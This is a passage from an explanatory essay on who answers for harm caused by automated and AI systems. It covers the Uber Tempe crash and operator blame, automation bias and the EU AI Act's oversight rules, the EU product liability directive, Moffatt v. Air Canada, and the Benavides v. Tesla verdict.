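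The laws differ in their penalties. The Australian law has no fine for an executive who simply fails to take reasonable steps, but the regulators can disqualify the person, and the firm must cut their variable pay. To ensure there is pay left to cut, the firm generally has to hold back at least 40% of an accountable person's variable pay for at least four years. British banks also defer bonuses, but under separate pay rules.

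Deferring part of an executive's pay is useful when an AI system's faults emerge slowly. A bad IT migration is obvious within days, but a lending model that gradually becomes unfair to some group of customers may run for years before anyone notices. The executive may have left by then, and withholding pay is easier than recovering it. But the firm decides how much to cut, and it may share the blame. In the TSB case, an outside body weighed the executive's conduct and published its reasons, which other firms can learn from.

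### Can someone answer for a model they don't understand?

HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that some in the industry consider it unfair and unduly burdensome to hold senior managers accountable for AI systems they do not fully understand, and that the FCA replies that some understanding is reasonable to expect. The objection has force, because if even the model's engineers don't fully understand it, the senior manager may not understand it any better than a clerk would.

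The usual reply is that managers answer for how the model is controlled, not for its reasoning. Both cases fit this. The PRA said Abarca should have questioned a supplier's letter, not that he should have found the coding faults. At Knight, an executive who had never read the router's code could have asked how much money it could lose before something stopped it. People already accept that hospital directors answer for the safety of surgery they could not perform.

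The reply works best where a manager can put a firm limit around the model, as the nuclear regulators recommend. A cap on exposure protects the firm however oddly the model behaves. The reply works less well where no such limit can contain the harm. A chatbot that gives slightly bad advice to thousands of customers breaches no limit on any single day, so the firm has to track what happens to those customers to catch the problem. The FCA asks firms to do this, but a manager then needs to know which customers to compare and what counts as a bad outcome, and those questions are as much about the model's behaviour as about the process.

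A duty to control something also assumes that control is possible. If no available test would have revealed the fault, a manager who ran every test has taken reasonable steps. The manager could then be held accountable only for the earlier decision to use the system, and only if regulators are willing to count not using it as a reasonable step.

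## Can a person watching the system be held responsible for it?

Naming a senior manager settles who is accountable for the decision to use a system. Many companies also assign an employee to watch the system and step in when it goes wrong, and that employee is the easiest person to blame after an accident. Uber relied on such a person when it tested self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk.

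Uber's software was driving a modified Volvo along a mapped route that the test fleet had covered about 50,000 times. Rafaela Vasquez sat alone in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road with her hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and to take over in an emergency.

### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's record of its own decisions and a camera recording of the operator. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

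| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not detected anyone | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg; software classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object that was not moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle | Looking down |
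| 1.5 | Reclassified her as unknown and partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Reclassified her as a bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer around; held off braking for one second | Looked up about now |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and began to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged | Turned the wheel, at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The operator first braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

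The software detected Herzberg early enough but failed to predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. When it kept the same label long enough to make a prediction, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along the lane with the traffic. It did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

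Uber's engineers deliberately added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the software didn't signal the operator when it began. After the delay, the car braked firmly only if that could still prevent the collision, using at most about three-quarters of the force it could achieve on that road. If it was too late to avoid a collision, the car only slowed gently and sounded an alarm.

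The Volvo came with emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever the test software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The braking system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

### The operator and the company

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive, and she looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no interaction. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system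 as the probable cause.

It also found that Uber had contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The self-driving division had no safety department and no dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it put more cars on the road. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the footage. Its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, and it fired half of them. After the crash, Uber restored the second person and installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

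### How the law divided the consequences

The NTSB does not assign blame, so prosecutors had to decide separately whether anyone had committed a crime. Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Yavapai County. A year after the crash, Yavapai's chief prosecutor, Sheila Polk, told the Maricopa office that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (Polk, 2019). Her office did not explain its reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019), so it is unclear whether the obstacle was the evidence or the law.

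Prosecutors charged the backup driver of an autonomous Uber with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

Arizona's governor had the state suspend Uber's permission to test, and the company settled with Herzberg's family. But nobody was prosecuted for removing the second operator, switching off Volvo's automatic emergency braking or failing to review the footage.

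### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with the Tempe crash. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. Elish calls an operator a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and, indirectly, of the people who designed and run it. Elish argues that this can happen by accident as well as by design, because the operator is closest to the failure and news reports concentrate on them.

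Elish's main historical example is Three Mile Island, where operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generators, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also kept the plant running for weeks with a clogged pipe. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that the public account of the accident stopped there.

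Tempe is a less clear case than Three Mile Island. The Three Mile Island operators were trying to do their job with bad information, while Vasquez had a clear view of the road, a working brake and a rule against using her phone. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, treats her streaming of a show as an example of attention fading during passive monitoring, but the show began about three minutes before the car reached the public road. That looks more like a decision that the car didn't need watching. The NTSB, however, considered her distraction a typical effect of complacency, and she had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

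An operator can be partly at fault and still end up with everyone else's share of the blame, as this one did.

### The task that people do worst

An operator who does everything right can still fail at monitoring. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, usually watching for rare failures and taking over when one occurs. Operators who no longer run the process by hand lose their skill at it, but must take control when it is behaving most strangely.

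Bainbridge also drew on vigilance experiments to conclude that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens (quoted in the blog post *Ironies of automation*, acolyer, 2020). Before the crash, Uber required a break only after four and a half hours of sustained driving. Afterward it limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, still about eight times Bainbridge's figure.

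Better software can make the problem worse, because people are poorer at noticing failures in systems that rarely fail, according to research that the NTSB reviewed. The operator of a test car that made an obvious mistake every ten minutes would stay alert, but would come to think it was safe to look away if the mistakes were weeks apart. Operators of reactors that can run themselves would face the same difficulty.

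### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people who oversee the system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

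- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

In the chemical-plant accident, the clause on understanding would have mattered most. An operator who knew that the cooling controller had never handled a hot batch would have had a reason to watch that batch closely. The clause on stopping is harder to apply to a plant, because switching off a cooling controller does not stop the reaction. The provider would have to make sure the cooling went to a safe setting when somebody pressed the stop button.

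Article 14 sets a number of overseers only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border work. Uber, by contrast, reduced its operators from two to one.

Cars fall mostly under EU rules on vehicle approval rather than the Act. Since the 2026 amendments, the Act does not apply directly to machinery either, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent requirements for AI in machines.

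### A law that names a psychological bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to explicitly mention a cognitive bias. They doubt that its approach will work. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, but the deployer controls many of the causes, such as workload, fatigue and training. A provider might also assume that a warning in the manual is enough to comply. They argue that the word "effectively" in Article 14 demands more, and that a provider should have to check whether its measures work.

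Enforcement would be difficult because one bad decision rarely proves bias. A person can agree with a wrong output for good reasons or through an ordinary mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might, for instance, look at the time stamps on decisions. An overseer who approved 40 files in four minutes probably did not read them.

Sometimes nobody agrees on what the right decision was. In an example they discuss, a provider of hiring software defines fairness as selecting every group at a rate of at least 80% of the best-performing group's rate. If the system invites 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men to interview, the ratio is:

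0.30 / 0.40 = 75%

This is unfair by the provider's own rule, but one more invitation would have reversed that result, and the overseer may reasonably decide that the process was fair. A court would then have to apply discrimination law, which has relied more on context than on statistics. The court could hardly prove that automation bias had swayed the overseer without first settling what an unbiased overseer would have done.

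Pressure to avoid bias can also lead overseers to reject good outputs. A provider that fears penalties might design its system in a way that encourages this, and the resulting errors would harm the deployer and the people affected.

### What the Act leaves open

The deployer's main duty under Article 26 is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Neither article puts a duty on the overseer personally or settles whether an overseer who misses an error can be liable. National criminal, civil and employment law will decide that.

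Britain's rules on self-driving cars give the person in the driving seat immunity for how the car drives, but the AI Act gives overseers no similar protection. To comply with the Act, a deployer will probably keep records that the overseer completed the training, had authority to stop the system and was warned about automation bias. After an accident, those records protect the company, but they also help a prosecutor argue that the overseer knew the danger and ignored it. A court could reach the opposite conclusion if the records showed that the overseer had 300 cases to check in a day.

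### What happens when people oversee machines

Experiments give some idea of how quickly an overseer can take over. In a driving simulator, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people travelling at motorway speed to take back control from an automated system when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Zhang and colleagues (2019) found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds across 129 studies. People holding a phone or other device were slower.

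Uber's car was moving at 44 mph, so it would have covered about 53 metres in the 2.7 seconds of an average takeover and needed another 21 metres or so to stop under full braking. That total of 74 metres is almost exactly how far the car was from the point of impact when it came out of a bend and an attentive driver could first be expected to see Herzberg. An average takeover would therefore have left no margin, though an operator already watching the road with a foot over the brake should be faster. Vasquez had also shown that a warning could work. About 19 minutes before the crash, she took control within three seconds when the system signalled that it was about to disengage, but the alarm in the crash itself came 0.2 seconds before impact.

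Overseers can make mistakes even when they have plenty of time. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked on a standard scale, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were correct for the first ten scans but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Overall |
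|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The last column is a weighted average of the other two, since 70% of the suggestions were right:

overall = 0.7 × (correct when right) + 0.3 × (correct when wrong)

The suggestions were right on 28 of the 40 scans, or 70%. On these figures, less experienced readers did worse than if they had accepted every suggestion. On average they got five or six of those 28 scans wrong, and got only two or three of the 12 with bad suggestions right. Only the most experienced group did better than the suggestions alone, and not by much. The researchers chose the error rate, so the totals do not predict what would happen in a clinic, but accuracy fell sharply in every group when the suggestion was wrong.

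Overseers may also share the system's faults or not think it is their job to correct them. In a study that the EU's Joint Research Centre published in 2025, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Those given a system that discriminated were as likely to follow it as those given one designed to be fair. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Telling them about automation bias would probably not have changed that.

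There is less evidence on AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic published usage data on its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose above 40% with experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent's work overall, which may be a sensible use of their attention. But the data do not show how many errors they missed.

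### Does requiring oversight make things worse?

The legal scholar Ben Green sees results like these as a reason to distrust oversight rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the job the policies give them, so the rules do harm by making flawed systems look safe. An agency can buy software that it could not otherwise defend, assign an official to oversee it, and blame the official when the software fails. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and give the public a say before the system goes into use.

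In a related point about negligence, Htin argues that a regulator who requires a task people cannot reliably perform makes failure inevitable and turns the overseer into a "liability sponge". A social worker may be blamed for overriding a risk score if a child is then hurt, or for the score's bias after following it.

Defenders of oversight can reply that most of the failures came from bad conditions. Uber's operator was alone, on a repetitive route, with no warning until it was too late. Htin himself thinks oversight can work if companies design for it. A sentencing system could make judges write down their own reasoning before showing them the score. Software could signal when a case is unlike its training data. Operators could practise handling failures, as pilots do, instead of learning only how the system normally works.

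The mammogram study gives this reply limited support. Expertise more than doubled the share of wrong suggestions that readers resisted, but the best group still failed to resist more than half of them. Time, information and authority are necessary, and it takes a trial to find out whether they are enough for a particular task. Green's demand for evidence in advance would be a good rule even if he is too pessimistic.

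### When is blame fair?

The conditions for blaming an overseer can be specific enough to check. The table applies five of them to the Tempe operator.

| Condition | How to check it | Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Compare the time available with measured reaction times | Probably, if she was watching; not if she waited for the alarm |
| Enough information | Find out what the overseer could see without relying on the system that failed | Yes, she had a clear view |
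| Power to act | Check that the overseer could intervene without permission or punishment | Yes, by steering or braking |
| A task people can do | Measure how often trained overseers catch the same failure in normal working conditions | Unknown; Uber's own phone violations suggest a problem |
| A personal failing | Ask whether a careful person in the same position would have acted differently | Yes, she was streaming a show |

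She meets four of the five conditions, at least in part, so it was fair to hold her responsible for looking away. The fourth condition was the one the company controlled. It had reason to doubt that its operators were watching, and it responded by firing or retraining individuals while halving the number of people in each car.

The operator at the chemical plant had enough time and the power to act. But if the screen showed a normal batch, the operator lacked the necessary information, and the blame should go to whoever designed or approved the screen.

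Companies seldom measure the fourth condition, though they could. Airports insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine, and record how many the staff catch. A plant could do the same with simulated faults on a quiet night shift. If nine in ten trained operators miss a fault, it makes little sense to punish the one who was on duty when the fault was real, and the company should not count that operator as a safeguard. Uber used motorised dummies to train its operators to spot pedestrians, but on a closed course, with trainees who had been told what to look for.

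## Who pays when an automated decision causes harm?

Uber's operator received the only criminal sentence for the Tempe crash, but Elaine Herzberg's family settled with the company. Injured people usually seek compensation from whoever has insurance or assets, and a civil court decides whether that party owes them anything. When a model made the decision, the claim is often hard to prove.

### What a claimant has to prove

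In a negligence claim, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person or company would have, and so caused the harm. A model cannot be careless, so the claimant has to find a careless human decision behind it, such as skipping a test. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as an inequality, under which it is careless to omit a precaution if:

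B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose simulating hot batches at the chemical plant would have cost $20,000, and skipping the simulation left a 1% chance of a $5 million injury. The expected loss of $50,000 exceeded the cost of the simulation, so skipping it was careless. But P is hard to establish for a learned controller. The three nuclear regulators knew of no method for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail, so opposing experts can give a court very different figures.

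Under vicarious liability, a company pays for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if its managers were not careless. The claimant still has to show that an employee did something wrong. If a dispatcher carelessly sends a lorry down a flooded road, the haulage firm is liable. If a routing program sends it there, the firm may not be vicariously liable, because the program is not an employee and the firm's employees may have done nothing wrong.

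Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A cracked brake disc is easy to recognise as defective because it differs from other discs, but every copy of an AI model is the same. The claimant therefore has to argue that the design itself is unsafe, which is harder when nobody can say exactly how the model works.

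### Air Canada's chatbot

Sometimes nobody needs to know how the software works to decide who should pay. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares to travel to his grandmother's funeral. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that claim. The tribunal found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812,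 including interest and fees.

The decision does not bind other courts, and the case was unusually easy because a screenshot showed what the chatbot had written and the airline's own policy page showed that it was wrong. People injured by an AI controller rarely have evidence like that.

### The European directive

The European Union rewrote its 1985 product liability rules partly because it was unclear whether they covered software. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and a company that develops an AI system is its manufacturer. The rules exempt open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects.

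A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold, as well as foreseeable misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A warning in the manual cannot make an unsafe product safe. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Unpredictability is therefore a poor defence against a compensation claim, whatever philosophers decide about the responsibility gap.

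The directive also makes manufacturers liable for some defects that arise after the sale. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. A product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can send it updates. Anyone else who substantially modifies a product and puts it back into use is treated as its manufacturer, and continuous learning can amount to a substantial modification. A plant company that retrains a bought controller on its own data could therefore be liable as its manufacturer.

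Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, lost data, or damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work. Financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves create liability under it. If a bank's model wrongly refused a family a mortgage, the family would have to rely on other laws.

### When the evidence is inside the company

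The claimant still has to prove the defect and the causal link, but the directive helps in two ways. The first is that once claimants have presented enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order can cover documents the company has to compile for the purpose, and the judge can require the evidence to be presented understandably. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and judges can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who attends a hearing.

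The other is a set of presumptions, which the manufacturer may try to rebut:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the harm | The product was defective |
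| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The last row matters most for AI. National courts often demand a high degree of probability, but a claimant who faces excessive technical difficulty has to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. According to the preamble, machine learning is an example of a complex technology, and claimants need not explain which features of an AI system make their case hard to prove.

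The second row covers products that lack the logging equipment the law requires. It will have little effect on AI at first, because the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include keeping logs.

The new presumptions reduce what an expert has to prove, but the claimant still has to pay the expert, which is expensive. A claimant with no idea what went wrong may also still struggle to show that a defect is likely. *Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation for the European Commission that found only 547 product liability cases in 25 member states between 2000 and 2016, or about 32 a year.

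Manufacturers also keep a potentially broad defence. They do not have to pay if the most advanced knowledge available while the product was within their control could not have revealed the defect. The standard is what anyone could have discovered, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance. It could still argue that no test then available would have found a rare failure in a neural network. Courts will have to reconcile this defence with the preamble's remark about unexpected behaviour. Member states can remove the defence for particular types of product.

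### National laws and the directive that never came

The directive took effect on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. They have moved at different speeds. Germany's cabinet, for instance, approved a bill to replace the country's Product Liability Act in December 2025. If a state is late, claimants there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company, but judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

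The new rules cover products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 rules still apply to earlier products, so for years two claimants hurt by similar machines may have different rights. A substantial update could bring an older product under the new rules, since the directive treats a substantially modified product as new.

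The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who claim that someone was at fault. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* describes it as common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in such claims. It would also have let courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Industry groups had argued that the new product rules and the AI Act made it unnecessary, and the Commission was trying to simplify digital regulation. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, objected.

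The withdrawal matters most to people harmed by a deployer rather than a manufacturer. A job applicant unfairly rejected by a company's software, or a neighbour who blames a plant's managers for a leak, has to rely on national rules about fault and evidence, which vary across the 27 EU countries.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A large test case in American courts arose from a crash near Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, a driver-assistance package that steers and controls speed but requires an attentive driver. Autopilot restricted the car to 45 mph on that road, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.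 She died, and he was severely injured.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). It sounded no alarm and did not brake. McGee told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign.

In Florida, a claimant can prove a design defect by showing either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use or that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Both require expert testimony. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, could not say whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed by itself. The plaintiffs called the relationship between the systems "opaque" because complex algorithms controlled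 it.

They could win without solving that puzzle, because their main theories concerned limits that Tesla had chosen not to impose. According to a Marquette University Law School blog post on the verdict, they argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed it on this road. General Motors was already blocking its own system on unsuitable roads. In three months, Tesla's system had locked McGee out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention, and he often got it back by pulling over, shifting into Park and setting off again. A jury can judge choices like Tesla's without understanding the software, much as the PRA could judge Carlos Abarca without finding the coding faults.

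Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, and Tesla said no car sold in 2019 would have stopped. The judge let the jury see Tesla's night-time tests of other manufacturers' cars but excluded daytime tests at 25 mph because they were too unlike the crash.

Tesla's strongest argument was about causation. Drivers drop phones in every kind of car, and Cummings conceded that it was speculative whether McGee would have handled his phone without Autopilot. But the plaintiffs only had to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the crash, and a driver who knows the car will not steer itself has good reason to watch the road.

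### The $243 million

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and which Tesla alone had to pay:

Tesla's share of compensation = 33% × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

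total = $42.6 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million

The plaintiffs had offered to settle for $60 million, as Fortune (2025) reported, and Tesla refused.

Punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of the total, so they matter most in the later dispute. Tesla argued that Florida law allows them only for recklessness equivalent to manslaughter, and that this case does not qualify. It also argued that state law caps them at three times the compensation. Based on the full $129 million in compensation, the cap would be $387 million, which is well above the award, but Tesla says the cap applies to its own share. The table shows what Tesla would owe if a court accepted its fallback arguments.

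| | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury's verdict | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Punitive damages no higher than Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| The same, with total losses cut to $69 million | $22.8 million | $22.8 million | $45.5 million |

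In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. In July business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce supported Tesla, warning that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*, 2026). The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that Autopilot was defective and had misled McGee (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). In November Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the award (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

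### The missing collision snapshot

The plaintiffs nearly went to trial without the best record of what the car had detected. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla's servers within moments of the crash, then marked its own copy for deletion. A Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the server copy too. When a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre two months later, a technician gave him data and told him it was corrupted.

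Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it did not have the snapshot. In 2024 the plaintiffs got the car's computers back from the police and hired a hacker known online as greentheonly. Within minutes, he found the snapshot in a copy of the car's memory, along with proof that Tesla had received it. Tesla then acknowledged in court that its servers had held a copy all along.

Judge Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered the company to pay what the plaintiffs had spent retrieving them. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy". Tesla now argues that the subject was irrelevant and turned the jury against the company. The dispute could well have influenced the award, but nobody can tell by how much.

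Both sides claimed that the snapshot helped them. The car detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead, less than two seconds away at 62 mph. McGee acknowledged that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds, if he had been looking. So an attentive driver had plenty of time, as Tesla said, while an alarm at 170 feet would have given the driver less than the 2.7 seconds that drivers take on average to regain control. But a car needs roughly 140 to 160 feet to stop from that speed on a dry road, so immediate automatic braking might just have avoided the crash. Tesla replied that it had designed the braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked vehicle.

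Under the European directive, the court would have presumed a defect if the manufacturer failed to disclose such a record, whereas the Miami plaintiffs had to prove one. A presumption that the company can rebut seems fairer than leaving an angry jury to decide how much the missing data matters.

### "The AI did it"

Tesla blamed the driver, while Air Canada seemed to blame the software. California has restricted attempts to blame the software in civil cases since 1 January 2026. Under Assembly Bill 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

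The law does not make anyone liable by itself. The claimant still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground. It also leaves other defences intact, including:

- the AI did not cause the harm
- the defendant could not have foreseen it
- somebody else, perhaps the claimant, was partly at fault

Disputes are likely over foreseeability. It is no longer a defence that the model decided by itself, but a developer can still argue that no reasonable developer could have foreseen what the model would do, and a skilled lawyer can recast the first argument as the second. The second argument makes the developer's own conduct the issue, because the developer has to show what it tested and why that was reasonable, which is roughly what Matthias's critics think it should answer for.

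The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It was not law as of early December 2026.

### Doctors and oracles

When a professional uses an AI system, both the professional and the system's maker may be liable, and their shares of the liability can depend on how well the system explains its conclusions. Wei and colleagues compare two imaginary diagnostic systems. The "Oracle" gives an answer without reasons, while the "AI Colleague" explains its conclusions as fully as a doctor would.

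A doctor who follows a wrong Oracle can say that nobody could have spotted the mistake, so the maker may bear some or all of the liability. A doctor who overrules a correct Oracle is liable alone. Suppose the system is right with probability p, full liability costs L, and a doctor who follows a wrong answer bears a share s of it. Then:

expected cost of agreeing = (1 − p) × s × L

expected cost of disagreeing = p × L

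Agreeing is cheaper for the doctor whenever p is greater than s / (1 + s). If the doctor would bear a quarter of the liability, the threshold is 20%, so agreeing costs the doctor less even when the system is wrong almost four times out of five. No regulator would approve such a system, but the incentive to agree is even stronger with an accurate one. Wei and colleagues consider this a new form of defensive medicine, in which doctors protect themselves from lawsuits instead of doing what is best for the patient. The calculation leaves out whatever the doctor has noticed about the particular patient, which can be a good reason to disagree.

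With the AI Colleague, the doctor can check the reasoning and is fully liable for accepting a bad diagnosis or rejecting a good one. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on the doctor's diligence, k, and the system's explainability, E, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Checking costs the doctor less than always agreeing if k is above:

(1 − pE) / ((1 − p)E + 1 − pE)

When a system is right 70% of the time and its explanations are perfect, the threshold of carefulness above which a doctor benefits from thinking independently is 0.5. If the explanations are half as good, the threshold rises to about 0.81. Good explanations therefore make independent thinking worthwhile for a doctor of average carefulness.

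The result depends on doctors catching more of a system's errors when the system is more accurate. Research on monitoring suggests they catch fewer, because people tend to stop checking a system that is rarely wrong.

Wei and colleagues also write that once a system is accurate enough for approval, explainability matters more to its maker than further accuracy, because it moves responsibility to the doctor. A hospital could end up with explanations that a busy doctor has no time to read, and the doctor would become the moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the system's errors. Liability would return to the maker if the explanation did not match how the system had reached its answer and a diligent doctor could not have noticed, though the mismatch is difficult to prove.

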